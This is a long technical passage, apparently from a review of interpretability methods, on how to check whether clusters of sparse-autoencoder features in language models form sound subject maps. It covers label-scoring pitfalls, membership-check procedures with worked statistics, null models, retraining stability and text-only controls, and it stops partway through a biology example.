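Some test sets let a scorer do well without reading the label. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined fuzzing results stored on Neuronpedia for 500 features of GPT-2 Small. Neuronpedia had cropped most active passages so that the strongest activation fell on the middle token. As a result, the marks included the middle token in nearly all active passages but hardly any inactive ones.

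Answering "yes" whenever the middle token has a mark gave an accuracy of 0.979, averaged over active and inactive passages. The language models that had read the labels scored 0.838. Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen rebuilt them from the pipeline's code and had to infer which version it used. When he assumed random positions for the marks in inactive passages, this rule still scored 0.880.

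The scorers probably weren't relying on this shortcut. They seldom followed it in the few cases where it gave the wrong answer, and a separate test found no evidence that such cues change which features score best. Even so, a score of 0.84 means little without a baseline. Chen recommends reporting the score of the best rule that ignores the label, and also shows how far a scorer's result falls when the scorer reads another feature's label.

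A label can also be accurate even if the language model has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on transformers with random weights. In many settings, labels for the resulting features scored about as well as those for trained models. Labels scored much worse when the autoencoder was randomised instead, at only about 0.55 in the tests by Paulo and colleagues. A good score shows that a person or a model can describe when the feature is active, which is enough for a membership check, but it doesn't show where the pattern came from.

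The choice of inactive passages also matters. Most features are active on less than 0.1% of text, so random inactive passages are usually about unrelated subjects. Even a label as broad as "chemistry" would distinguish passages that activate a feature for acids from recipes and sports reports. Paulo and colleagues suggest using passages on which a similar feature is active, and cite earlier work in which many labels failed to distinguish a feature from its close neighbours.

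*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* includes such a test, with up to 50 harder inactive passages per feature. It also uses separate sets of articles for writing and testing labels, and has two language models test each other's labels. A label that fails the harder test can still put its feature under the right subject in a map. For example, if a label can't separate strong acids from weak acids, the features for both still go under chemistry.

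### Faults that put a feature under the wrong subject

Labels based only on the strongest activations tend to be too narrow. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature whose strongest examples concern buffers, meaning things that separate or protect, including buffers in chemical reactions. Examples from the whole range of activations also include "buff" and the television character Buffy. The label based on the strongest examples scored 0.74 on detection, and the label based on the whole range scored 0.93. Someone reading only the narrower label might well file the feature under chemistry, although it partly tracks the letters "buff".

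Sampling the whole range can also produce a label that is too vague. For a feature about food and leftovers, it gave a label about prepositions, articles and possession, which scored 0.54, while the label from the strongest examples scored 0.89. Neither way of sampling is always better, so it is sensible to write a label from each and keep the one that scores higher on new text.

Weak activations can be a problem even without a label. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) found that, for the less interpretable features, accuracy dropped sharply from the strongest examples to the weakest. A feature's top ten passages may all seem to be about thermodynamics, while the rest have no recognisable subject.

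Other labels name a subject when the feature actually responds to a spelling. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a feature that is active on words beginning with "sta", such as "station", "static" and "Stanford". A labeller that happened to see several uses of "static" could label it a physics feature. The dictionary has a second feature for "state", the one "sta" word that the first seemed to leave out. Each feature's label looked accurate by itself, and an expert could see the arbitrary division between them only by reading their texts side by side.

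A label can also be a list of unrelated things. Marcílio-Jr and Eler give one that covers file extensions, the "M" in "M.V.P." and the words "eyes", "dry" and "nasal". The feature with this label is in their group for programming, glyphs and emojis, along with a feature for colour words in figure legends and the hyphens in words like "quad-core".

The grading rubric in *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) gives its lowest mark to this kind of grab bag and to labels too broad to use. It also withholds credit from labels that describe only the topic of the whole sentence. A subject map needs that topic, so a quality filter designed for another purpose could remove some of the most useful features.

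Two newer approaches may reduce these faults. *Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) replaces free-text labels with a structured language, which was as accurate as ordinary descriptions and more consistent. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026), an agent proposes rival labels and tests them with targeted prompts. The agent's labels for Gemma 2 features were better than those written in a single attempt.

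A label based on activating text can be accurate and still miss the feature's effect on the model's output. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a feature that activates on sentences about business competition and promotes the idea of war, as in "trade war" or "bidding war". This feature belongs under economics if it is classified by its input, but under military affairs if it is classified by its output.

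To see how common this is, they compared two labels for each of 100 features, an input label from the texts that activate it and an output label from the tokens it promotes. The labels were similar for 41% of the features. For 23%, the labels described different aspects that made sense together. One of these features had an input label about political events and an output label about days, weeks and months. For another 23%, the output label was a more general version of the input label, and for the remaining 13% the two had no clear connection.

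They also tested labels by setting a feature to a high value while the model wrote text. A judge then used the label to pick that text out from two others written with different features set high. For residual-stream features of Gemma 2 2B, the judge was right 49.2% of the time with labels based on activating texts and 56.5% with labels based on promoted tokens, compared with 33% for guessing. Labels based on both kinds of evidence did best overall. Most subject maps describe the inputs that activate features, not the features' effects on output, and a check should test whichever of the two the map describes.

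The best available estimate of how many labels are sound is rough. Kim and colleagues had three interpretability researchers sort the 16,384 features of a dictionary for layer 31 of Gemma 2 9B. They found that 45% to 51% of features had labels that fitted, and 43% to 46% had no coherent pattern to label. However, each researcher assigned a final category to only around 100 features, and a classifier extended those judgments to the rest. Against a more careful set of judgments, the researchers' own decisions scored 0.60 to 0.65 out of 1, and the classifier's only 0.23 to 0.29. If the estimate is even roughly right, a map that assigns every feature a subject will include many features that have none.

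### A procedure for checking membership

Since labels have all these faults, a membership check needs to look at the features themselves. The following procedure combines precautions from several of these studies:

1. Split the cluster's members into two parts at random. Use the labels in one part to choose a name, and write down what the subject includes and leaves out.
2. Draw a random sample from the other part. Draw a separate sample of members near the edge, meaning those almost as close to another cluster.
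3. Draw a random sample of outsiders, which are features from the rest of the dictionary.
4. Shuffle all the samples together. Hide the cluster's name and membership from the judges, and have them choose from a list of subjects that allows several answers or none.
5. Show the judges passages from the whole range of activations, taken from documents that the labeller did not see. After they record a verdict, show them the label and let them record another.
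6. Have at least two judges work independently, report how well they agree, and let a third settle the differences.

Naming the cluster from one part of its members and testing the name on another prevents the name from being fitted to the features that test it. The edge sample shows whether the cluster's boundary is sharp or gradual, but it should stay out of the main estimate because edge members are likely to fit worse than average. Including features from outside the cluster shows what the cluster missed and keeps the judges from assuming that everything they see belongs together.

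The order in step 5 matters because labels influence judges. In the study by Kim and colleagues, one researcher read summaries of the labels before the texts and later reversed three verdicts. For one feature, the summary was "missing", and the researcher at first found few passages that matched, but on a closer look found paraphrases such as "citation omitted". The other two researchers read the texts first and had no such reversals. Three people are too few to measure the size of the effect, but reading the texts first is safer and takes no extra work.

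Those researchers took 45 to 56 seconds per feature to judge whether a label fitted, so one person could check 250 features in three to four hours. A language model could do a first pass, preferably not the one that wrote the labels. Numerical scores alone can't replace reading, because a rule based only on them accepted 58% of the features that had no coherent pattern.

Some features will not activate anywhere in the recorded text, and judges should set these aside instead of guessing from the label. More text may activate some of them. Gur-Arieh and colleagues activated 62% of a sample of supposedly dead residual-stream features by constructing prompts from the tokens associated with each feature's output. But most of the successful prompts contained only a start marker and a single token, which gives a judge little to read.

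### A worked example

Suppose a dictionary has 10,000 features, and an algorithm has put 200 of them in a cluster named "mechanical engineering". Two judges read 50 members sampled at random. They both accept 38, both reject 6, and disagree on the other 6, each accepting 3 that the other rejects. A third judge accepts 3 of the disputed features, so 41 of the 50 fit.

The two judges agree on 44 of 50 features, or 88%. That sounds better than it is, because two people who each accept most features will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

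$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if the judges' verdicts were unrelated. Each judge accepts 41 of 50, or 82%, so $p_e$ is 0.82² + 0.18² = 0.705. Kappa is therefore 0.59, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Kim and colleagues report values between 0.48 and 0.66 for their three researchers, who had the different task of diagnosing labels.

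Precision is the share of a cluster's members that belong to the subject. In the sample, 41 of 50 members did, which gives an estimated precision of 0.82, with a 95% interval from 0.69 to 0.90. At that rate, about 164 of the cluster's 200 members belong to the subject.

Recall is the share of the subject's features that the cluster contains, and estimating it requires the outsiders. The judges read 200 of the 9,800 features outside the cluster and find that 3 fit. If the same share holds for the rest, the cluster has missed about 147:

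$$\frac{3}{200} \times 9{,}800 = 147 \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{164}{164 + 147} \approx 0.53$$

This estimate is much less certain than the precision. Three in 200 is 1.5%, with a 95% interval from about 0.5% to 4.3%. The number of missed features could therefore range from 50 to 423, and recall from 0.28 to 0.77, before allowing for the uncertainty in the 164.

Counting only the cluster's members puts mechanical engineering at 2% of the dictionary. The better estimate is 311 features, or 3.1%, though uncertainty from the outsider sample alone gives a range of 2.1% to 5.9%. Physics might look twice as large as engineering on a map only because the physics cluster has better recall.

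Small errors by the judges also affect the estimate far more outside the cluster than inside it. Wrongly accepting 1% of the outside features would add about 98 features to the estimate, two-thirds of the 147, so each outside feature the judges accept is worth reading a second time.

Reading more outsiders narrows the range slowly. If the judges found 12 fits among 800 outsiders, recall would still be 0.53, with a range from 0.39 to 0.66, but each judge would need at least 10 hours for the outsiders alone. Sampling heavily from neighbouring clusters, such as physics and materials science, is more efficient because missed features are likely to be there. The count from each region then has to be scaled up separately, since a plain average would make missed features look too common. The distant regions still need a reasonable sample, because even a tiny share of 9,000 features can be many.

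### Circular checks

A check is circular if it relies on the same information that produced the clusters. The clearest case is a map built from label embeddings and checked by reading the labels. If someone shuffled all the labels among the features before building the map, the algorithm would still find the same groups of labels. The mechanical engineering cluster would still contain labels about gears, turbines and bearings, and judges who read only the labels would measure the same precision, although the map would no longer have any connection to the language model.

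Anyone reading the texts that activate the features would notice the shuffle immediately. If about 3.1% of the dictionary's features are about mechanical engineering, only about 3.1% of the shuffled cluster's members would have activating texts about that subject.

Real labels aren't shuffled, so the error is smaller, but it always makes the map look more accurate than it is. In the worked example, judges who read only the labels might accept 46 of the 50 members, for a precision of 0.92 instead of 0.82. The extra five would be features with labels such as "references to engines" whose texts are about search engines, or "gear" features that are mostly active on camping equipment. The clustering put them in the group because of their misleading labels, and judges reading the same labels would accept them.

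Other kinds of overlap between labelling and testing are harder to notice. Chen found that the current version of delphi, the software that Paulo and colleagues released, tests each label on 50 active passages, 10 of which the labeller has already seen. Using one language model to both write and judge labels can also hide mistakes it makes in both roles, so it is worth having two models test each other's labels.

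Which evidence counts as independent depends on how the map was made:

| Basis of the clusters | Circular check | More independent check |
|---|---|---|
| Label embeddings | Reading the labels | Activating texts from new documents, or decoder directions |
| Co-occurrence | Co-occurrence in the same documents | Activating texts from a different collection, covering several subjects |
| Decoder directions | Closeness of the directions | Activating texts or labels |

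Clusters built from co-occurrence can include features for style, such as one for the figure captions in an engineering textbook. Checking that feature on documents about other subjects, rather than on more passages from the same textbook, would show that it is active on captions regardless of subject.

The label-free method of assigning features compares their activity on text about a known subject with their activity on general text. It can also serve as a check if the documents are new. It needs few human judgments and works best for broad subjects with plenty of text.

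Decoder directions can provide evidence for a map made from labels. If the directions of a cluster's members are closer to each other than to those of other features that are active equally often, the labels reflect structure that is also present in the dictionary's weights. A negative result is harder to interpret, because features for the same subject may have unrelated directions. The evidence is also less independent if the labeller's input included the tokens that each feature promotes, as it did in the study by Bricken and colleagues, because those tokens depend on the decoder direction.

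### Reading a disagreement

When a member fails the check, comparing the verdict from the texts with the verdict from the label usually shows what went wrong.

| Texts | Label | Likely explanation | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit the subject | Doesn't fit | The label is wrong | Write a new label and keep the feature |
| Don't fit | Fits | The label is wrong and may have misled the clustering | Write a new label and move the feature |
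| Don't fit | Doesn't fit | The cluster is wrong | Move the feature |
| Fit this subject and others | Names one subject or a general idea | The feature spans subjects | List it under each subject |
| Have no common pattern | Vague or a list | The feature has no clear meaning | Leave it off the map |

A "vibration" feature that is active on texts about bridges, loudspeakers and molecules spans several subjects, and counting it as an error would understate the cluster's quality. Judges should still apply a consistent standard, because almost any feature for measurement or comparison will sometimes be active on engineering text, and accepting all of them would make the cluster look better than it is. The comparison with general text can help judges decide which of these features to accept.

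The pattern of failures also shows what to fix. If most of the nine rejected members in the worked example had wrong labels, a better labeller would fix the map. If their labels were accurate and they belonged to physics, the boundary between the two clusters would be in the wrong place. If the judges mainly disagree with each other over materials science, the problem is the subject's written definition, and the judges should settle it before anyone changes the clusters.

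### Which maps have reported a check

Few published maps include this kind of evidence. Marcílio-Jr and Eler reported no membership check for Concept Explorer, and Goodfire picked out its clusters by eye. *The Birth of Knowledge* scored its labels but not the match between features and subjects. Girrbach and Akata came closer with their odd-word-out test, but it checks the words that describe a topic, not the features in it.

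In *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested groups of features against text. They trained autoencoders on embeddings of about 272,000 astronomy abstracts and 153,000 machine-learning abstracts, then grouped features that were active on the same abstracts into families, typically of five to seven features. GPT-4o wrote a description of each family from its members' labels, then used the description to predict which abstracts would activate the family.

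The typical F1 score was between 0.73 and 0.86, depending on the subject and the dictionary. The families came from co-occurrence and the test compared a description with actual activations, so this check avoids the circularity of rereading labels. However, it tested each family as a whole, so a family could score well even if one member didn't belong.

The scores also cover a favourable selection of features, because only those whose own labels scored at least 0.8 on two measures could join a family. Depending on the dictionary, only 23% to 41% of features ended up in a family that met the same standard. The dictionaries were also trained on the output of an embedding model for abstracts from a single field, where features are probably easier to label and group than those from a language model's activations on general text.

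## Testing whether the clusters reflect the model

A cluster can pass a membership check without being evidence about the model. Even if nearly all the members of a chemistry cluster are active on chemistry text, the algorithm may have grouped them only because chemistry words occur in the same documents. A map of the words alone would then contain the same group. Or the cluster may exist in one dictionary and disappear when someone trains another on the same data. Researchers test such explanations with null models, which are versions of the data with some part randomised. If a null model produces the same structure, the randomised part wasn't responsible for it.

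### Co-occurrence compared with geometry

Li and colleagues ran tests of this kind on their dictionary for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. The dictionary had about 16,000 features, of which an average of 41 were active per token. Their 50,000 documents came from the Pile, a public collection of papers, code, web pages and other text. They took at most 1,024 tokens (four blocks of 256) from each document and counted a feature as active if its activation was above 1. They then computed similarities from the co-occurrence counts with the phi coefficient and applied spectral clustering. The clustering did not use the decoder directions.

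To find out what each cluster specialised in, the researchers ran another 10,000 documents through the model and noted which cluster had the largest share of its features active in each block. They counted the results by type of text, using the Pile's record of each document's source. With two clusters, one was active mainly on code and mathematics and the other on English-language documents. With three, the English cluster split into one for short messages and dialogue, such as chat rooms and parliamentary proceedings, and one for scientific papers.

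The groups also occupied different regions in a t-SNE plot of the decoder directions. Because such plots can be misleading, Li and colleagues ran two numerical tests. In the first, they clustered the same features again by the cosine similarity of their decoder directions and used adjusted mutual information to measure how well the two clusterings agreed. In the second, they trained logistic regression, a simple classifier, on 80% of the features to predict a feature's co-occurrence group from its decoder direction, then tested it on the rest.

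The null model for the first test shuffled the cluster labels from the cosine clustering, and the null model for the second replaced the decoder directions with random ones. The real agreement was 954 standard deviations above the agreement with shuffled labels, and the real accuracy was 74 standard deviations above the accuracy with random directions.

Mutual information measures how much knowing a feature's group in one clustering reduces uncertainty about its group in the other. If $p(a,b)$ is the share of features in group $a$ of one clustering and group $b$ of the other, and $p(a)$ and $p(b)$ are the shares in each group separately, then

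$$\text{MI} = \sum_{a,b} p(a,b) \log_2 \frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

Suppose both clusterings divide the same 1,000 features in half, and 800 features fall in matching halves. The mutual information is then 0.28 bits, compared with 1 bit for a perfect match.

Unrelated clusterings also have some mutual information by luck, especially if the groups are small. Two random divisions of 1,000 features into 100 groups of ten would have about 3.4 bits out of a possible 6.6. The adjusted version subtracts this chance level, $E$:

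$$\text{AMI} = \frac{\text{MI} - E}{\tfrac{1}{2}(H_1 + H_2) - E}$$

$H_1$ and $H_2$ are the entropies of the two clusterings. Each measures the uncertainty about a feature's group when the other clustering is unknown. AMI is 1 when the clusterings match perfectly and averages 0 when they are random. In the two-group example, $E$ is below 0.001 bits, so AMI is also 0.28.

The agreement is 954 standard deviations above chance, so chance can't explain it, but it could still be weak. With 16,000 features, random agreement varies so little that even a weak relation is many standard deviations above it. For example, if both clusterings had two equal groups and 64% of the features fell in matching groups, compared with 50% expected by chance, the agreement would be about 900 standard deviations above chance, with an AMI of only 0.06.

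The tests establish that features that occur together in text tend to have similar decoder directions. Li and colleagues also found this for individual pairs. A feature had a higher phi coefficient with its nearest neighbours by direction than with randomly chosen features, and the difference was larger at layer 12 than at layer 0.

Neither test shows that the groups have sharp boundaries. Spectral clustering returns three groups if the user sets $K$ to 3, even when the features form one continuous spread. If features ranged smoothly from pure code to pure prose, a classifier could still predict fairly well which side of a cut each feature fell on.

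The groups are also far broader than most subjects. One combines mathematics with code, and another covers scientific papers in general. Li and colleagues limit their claim to clusters "at coarse enough scale", and the result doesn't show whether physics features separate from chemistry features.

Part of the relation between co-occurrence and direction may come from the autoencoder's design. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, trained several designs on the same activations from Pythia-160M. In the most constrained design, each feature's encoder vector had to equal its decoder vector, and there was no adjustable threshold. Suppose two features in this design have directions with a dot product of 0.5, and both should have an activation of 1. The activation vector is the sum of the two directions, so each encoder computes 1.5, which is 1 from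 its own feature plus 0.5 from the other. Training can remove this error by making the two directions perpendicular.

In that design, pairs of features that were often and strongly active together did have nearly orthogonal directions. When the encoder vectors could differ from the decoder vectors, many such pairs had similar directions, even though the language model was the same. Costa and Tolooshams counted joint activity on single tokens, so their result doesn't overturn the one for 256-token blocks, but it is a good reason to repeat the tests with a second design.

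*The Geometry of Concepts* also compares clustering across layers, but its result is poor evidence that the middle layers are more clustered. Li and colleagues define clustering entropy as the entropy of a Gaussian cloud with the same covariance as the features, minus the features' own estimated entropy. Entropy here measures how spread out the points are, so higher clustering entropy should mean more clustering. Yet the paper describes the middle layers as both strongly clustered and lower in clustering entropy. Perhaps it plots the features' own entropy instead, which would make the wording consistent.

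### Shuffles and other cluster counts

A simple control for a named cluster is to shuffle the subjects that judges gave the features and recount how many members belong to the cluster's subject. In the invented mechanical engineering example, shuffling would cut the count from an estimated 164 to about six. Most clusters that anyone thought worth naming will pass this test easily, so it mainly catches scores that seem high but are close to chance.

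*From Token Lists to Graph Motifs* reports a purity score that random clusters would probably roughly match. It sorted features by the type of token near their activations (symbols, letters, digits or a mixture) and scored clusters by purity, the share of features that belong to the most common type in their cluster. Ten clusters based on decoder cosine had a purity of 0.754. Letters were not the most common type in any of the ten, and the clusters where symbols were most common also had a purity of 0.754, so symbols were probably the most common type in all of them. If so, 0.754 is just the share of symbol features in the sample.

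For clusters based on co-occurrence, a stricter shuffle moves each feature's active blocks to random positions, but only within documents of the same type. A "solvents" feature that was active in 300 blocks of research papers would still be active in 300 such blocks, but they would be random blocks rather than the ones about chemistry. If a cluster appears after this shuffle, document type is enough to explain it. The groups for code and mathematics, for dialogue, and for scientific papers might well reappear, because they closely follow the Pile's sources. If a chemistry cluster disappeared, it would depend on something more specific than document type, though this could still be the words in the text.

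Changing the number of clusters, $K$, takes little extra work. Raising $K$ should leave a robust group intact or divide it, without mixing its members into other groups. When Li and colleagues went from two groups to three, the change mainly divided the English group, which fits this pattern. If a physics cluster appears at $K = 20$ but its members are scattered over six clusters at $K = 25$, it probably depends on where the algorithm happened to draw the boundaries.

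### Retrained dictionaries

A sparse autoencoder starts training from random weights, determined by a number called the seed. If the features already existed in the model, autoencoders trained with different seeds should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by changing only the seed, not the data or its order.

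They paired the features of two dictionaries with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one matching with the highest average similarity. They did this once for the encoder vectors and once for the decoder vectors. A feature counted as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. Two dictionaries of about 32,000 features for a layer of Pythia-160M shared 42% of their features, and two dictionaries of 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B shared 30%. When they compared nine dictionaries for the Pythia layer, about 35% of the features in each had no counterpart in the other eight.

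Many of the unmatched features had good labels. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its label scored 0.865 on detection, but its similarity to its partner in the other dictionary was only 0.10. Such a feature would pass a membership check even though a second training run might not produce it.

Wider dictionaries shared fewer features, which is a problem for subject maps because rare technical concepts need wide dictionaries. Longer training increased the overlap. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* compared dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B with a reference dictionary trained on 500 million tokens. Under a strict matching rule, 2% of features matched the reference after 5 million tokens and 29% after 50 million, even though reconstruction at 5 million was already close to the reference dictionary's.

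Paulo and Belrose learned from Google's interpretability team that every dictionary in Gemma Scope started from the same seed. Agreement between two of these dictionaries therefore doesn't show that the same features would appear after retraining with a different seed.

Later work is more encouraging. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 dictionaries of 16,384 features on layer 7 of GPT-2. They looked for each feature of one dictionary in the others, counting a match when two features' decoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. On average, a feature had a match in about 75% of the other dictionaries. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 42% for Pythia, because the matching rule ignores the encoder vectors and the model and layer are different.

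Most features reappeared either nearly always or hardly ever, in proportions that depended on the type of autoencoder:

| Design | Active features per token | Variance explained | Features that reappear in at least 95% of runs | Features that reappear in at most 5% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| Hierarchical TopK | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
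| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

The features that rarely reappeared were more often about spelling than meaning. The word "substring" occurred in 38.9% of their labels, against 11.3% for the reproducible ones. Removing them also degraded the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less, so a subject map would probably lose little by dropping them. A simpler rule is available when there are fewer runs. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses three seeds and calls a feature stable if it has a match in both of the other dictionaries.

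Dropping every unmatched feature could still remove real structure. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the features that did not reappear lay in roughly the same lower-dimensional part of the activation space in every run. Many pairs of axes describe a plane equally well, so two training runs can produce different pairs for the same plane. The researchers produced this effect with synthetic data in which 20 of the 100 true features lay in one plane. Features outside the plane reappeared almost every time, and those inside it only about a quarter of the time. A chemistry cluster could therefore persist from run to run while some of its members changed, though Gerasimov and colleagues did not test subject clusters.

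### Measuring whether clusters survive retraining

A direct way to measure stability is to match the features of the dictionaries from runs A and B, cluster each dictionary separately, and calculate the share of feature pairs in the same cluster in run A that are also in the same cluster in run B.

In an invented example, two runs have eight matched features, which form these clusters:

| Run | Physics | Chemistry |
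|---|---|---|
| A | magnetic field, voltage, lens, equilibrium | acid, polymer, catalyst, solvent |
| B | magnetic field, voltage, lens | acid, polymer, catalyst, solvent, equilibrium |

A group of four contains six pairs, so run A puts 12 pairs together. Run B separates the three that match "equilibrium" with a physics feature. The other nine stay together, so the stability is 9/12, or 75%.

This figure needs a chance level. Run B puts 13 of the 28 possible pairs together, so about 46% of run A's pairs would stay together even if the two clusterings were unrelated. The adjusted Rand index corrects for this, much as AMI does:

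$$\frac{9 - \frac{12 \times 13}{28}}{\frac{12 + 13}{2} - \frac{12 \times 13}{28}} \approx 0.49$$

The 9 is the number of pairs grouped together in both runs, and $12 \times 13 / 28$ is the number expected by chance. The index is 1 for identical clusterings and averages 0 for unrelated ones.

The plain percentage should leave out pairs that are apart in both runs. A map with 50 subjects has so many of these pairs that including them would push the score close to 100% whatever happened inside the subjects. A single total can also hide the results for small clusters, because large clusters contribute far more pairs. A programming cluster with 1,000 features has 499,500 pairs and an optics cluster with 50 has 1,225, so a separate figure for each subject is more informative.

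The stability score should be reported with the share of features that have a match. If only 42% of features match, and having a match is unrelated to subject, the score covers about 18% of all pairs (0.42²). A map could then keep 90% of its matched pairs together while most of the dictionary remains untested. Comparing clusters by the text that activates them includes the unmatched features too. If the chemistry clusters from runs A and B are active in mostly the same blocks, both runs have found the subject, even if the features in those clusters don't match.

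Varying one thing at a time also helps. Rerunning k-means on the same dictionary tests the clustering algorithm, using a new sample of documents tests the recording text, and training the autoencoder with a new seed tests the dictionary.

Changing the dictionary's width is another test, but feature splitting prevents one-to-one matching. A better check links each feature in the wide dictionary to its nearest neighbour in the narrow one. If "acids" is in the chemistry cluster of the narrow dictionary, then "strong acids" and "weak acids" should both be in the chemistry cluster of the wide one. The score can be the share of linked features that fall in the corresponding cluster.

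### Randomised dictionaries and models

All these retrained dictionaries have learned directions. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested how much that learning matters. They trained three versions of a 73,728-feature dictionary on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. In one they froze the decoder directions at their random starting values, in another they froze the encoder vectors at theirs, and in the third they let the decoder directions move only slightly.

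These restricted dictionaries scored about as well as normal ones: 0.87 against 0.90 for their labels, 0.69 against 0.72 on whether single features could identify a concept, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing facts through the features. Good scores on these tests therefore don't establish that a dictionary found the model's own units.

A dictionary with a frozen decoder would be a stricter null model for the relation between co-occurrence and direction. When Li and colleagues swapped in random directions, those directions were unrelated to when each feature was active. A frozen decoder's directions are also random, but training fits each feature's activity to its direction, so two features whose directions happen to be close may become active on similar text. If such a dictionary reproduced much of the relation, less of it could be attributed to the learned directions.

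Another null model comes from training a normal dictionary on the activations of a randomised language model. Heap and colleagues compared several versions of the Pythia models. In one, they replaced all the weights with random numbers of similar size. In another, they kept the trained token embeddings, the vectors that tokens have before the first layer. Labels didn't reliably distinguish the randomised models from trained ones, but the variety of tokens that activated each feature did. Most features in the randomised models were active on only one or a few distinct tokens at every depth, while features in the trained models covered a wider variety of tokens in later layers.

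Reproducibility also distinguishes a trained model from a random one. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of features that reappeared in nearly every run fell sharply, although many labels still scored well.

The subject map of a random model would depend on how the map measures similarity. A random model can have a feature for the token "enzyme" and another for "protein". These features would often be active in the same 256-token block because the words occur together in biology texts, so a map based on co-occurrence would probably have a biology cluster. A map based on decoder directions probably wouldn't, since the two tokens start out with unrelated random vectors.

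Comparing the randomised versions can narrow down where a direction-based cluster comes from. If the biology cluster appears with random layers and trained embeddings, similarities between single words are enough to produce it. If it appears only in the fully trained model, it depends on something the layers learned.

### A map made from the text alone

The last control leaves out the language model. It uses the same documents and blocks as the subject map but counts words instead of features, then clusters the words by co-occurrence. To compare the two maps, one can assign each block to the feature cluster with the largest share of its members active and to the word cluster with the largest share of its words present, then compute the AMI between the two sets of assignments.

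This is the strictest test of a claim about the model, because clusters that come entirely from the text can pass the others. Chemistry words occur together regardless of the dictionary's seed, its width, or the number of clusters. The clusters in the decoder directions may disappear in a random model, but that shows only that training was necessary. Training could have merely copied word statistics into the weights.

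Word statistics can probably explain a lot, given how often the feature-based topics of Zheng and colleagues matched word-based ones, and given the link that Girrbach and Akata proved between sparse autoencoders and topic models. Word counts can also produce the kind of nested structure that a hierarchical subject map displays. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, studied nouns in WordNet, a database that arranges words from general to specific. They measured how much more often two words occur near each other than chance would predict:

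$$M_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij} - P_i P_j}{\tfrac{1}{2}\,(P_{ij} + P_i P_j)}$$

Here $P_{ij}$ is the probability that words $i$ and $j$ occur within the same short stretch of text, and $P_i$ and $P_j$ are the probabilities of the individual words. $M_{ij}$ is zero if the words are unrelated, and on average it falls as they get further apart in WordNet.

Nava and Wyart proved that if $M_{ij}$ is positive and falls steadily with distance in a regular tree, its leading eigenvectors divide the tree from coarse to fine. Among words for organisms, the first division separates plants from animals, and later ones separate flowers from trees and birds from fish. They found the predicted pattern in word2vec, a simple method that derives word vectors from co-occurrence, and in the output vectors that Gemma 2B uses to score each possible next token. These vectors belong to single words at the model's output,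 so features from a middle layer could behave differently. Still, word co-occurrence alone may explain a map that divides science into physics and biology, and then biology into genetics and ecology.

The text-only map should include indirect links between words. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) found that geometric patterns in word vectors survived large changes to the co-occurrence statistics behind them, because many words contribute to each pattern. Two technical terms can therefore be close together without appearing in the same block, as long as they co-occur with enough of the same words. A control that counts only direct co-occurrence would miss this and overstate how much the model contributes to the clusters.

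If the two maps agree, the clusters are no evidence of how the model works, because they would have appeared without it. The model may still organise its knowledge by subject. It learned from text, and a model that knows chemistry should reflect how people write about chemistry.

Better evidence would come from places where the maps differ. One test would compare pairs of features whose activating passages overlap equally in wording, to see whether pairs from the same subject still have closer decoder directions than pairs from different subjects. Features for the English word "voltage" and its German equivalent "Spannung" would also make a good test if they are active in separate collections of English and German documents. The passages would share few words, so a text-only map would have little basis for grouping the two features. If their decoder directions were close and those of features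 for unrelated English and German words were not, word counts from those documents would be a poor explanation.

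## Mapping the inside of one subject, with examples from biology and astronomy

A cluster for code or for scientific papers can form from the type of document alone. Texts within a single subject are more alike and share much of their vocabulary, so genetics is harder to separate from physiology than biology is from programming. But textbooks, thesauruses and medical coding systems already divide many fields into branches, and the map can be compared with those divisions.

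One way to get features for a single field is to train a dictionary on text from that field. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) did this for medicine and reported features that were more specific and easier to interpret than the medical features in Gemma Scope. Filtering a general dictionary instead requires no training, but it can't recover rare concepts that the dictionary lacks. Winnicki, Gnanasekaran and Darve used filtering for biology in *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features*, which follows one subject from the raw dictionary to a finished map.

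### Filtering a dictionary down to biology

Winnicki and colleagues started from Gemma Scope dictionaries for layers 20 and 21, each with about 65,000 features. They recorded activations on the textbook *Concepts of Biology*. A single sentence can activate thousands of features, many of them for punctuation or general turns of phrase, so the team also recorded activations on two other textbooks, *World History* and *Physical Geology*. A feature equally active in all three books is probably not about biology.

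The first stage produces a shortlist from three statistics. Support is how much of the biology text activates the feature. Enrichment is how much more characteristic the feature is of the biology text than of the other two books. Localisation is how far its activity is concentrated in particular chapters or subchapters. An invented example shows how they differ:

| Feature | Biology sentences | History and geology sentences | Share of its biology sentences in one subchapter |
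|---|---|---|---|
| Alveoli (air sacs in the lungs) | 0.6% | 0% | 85% |
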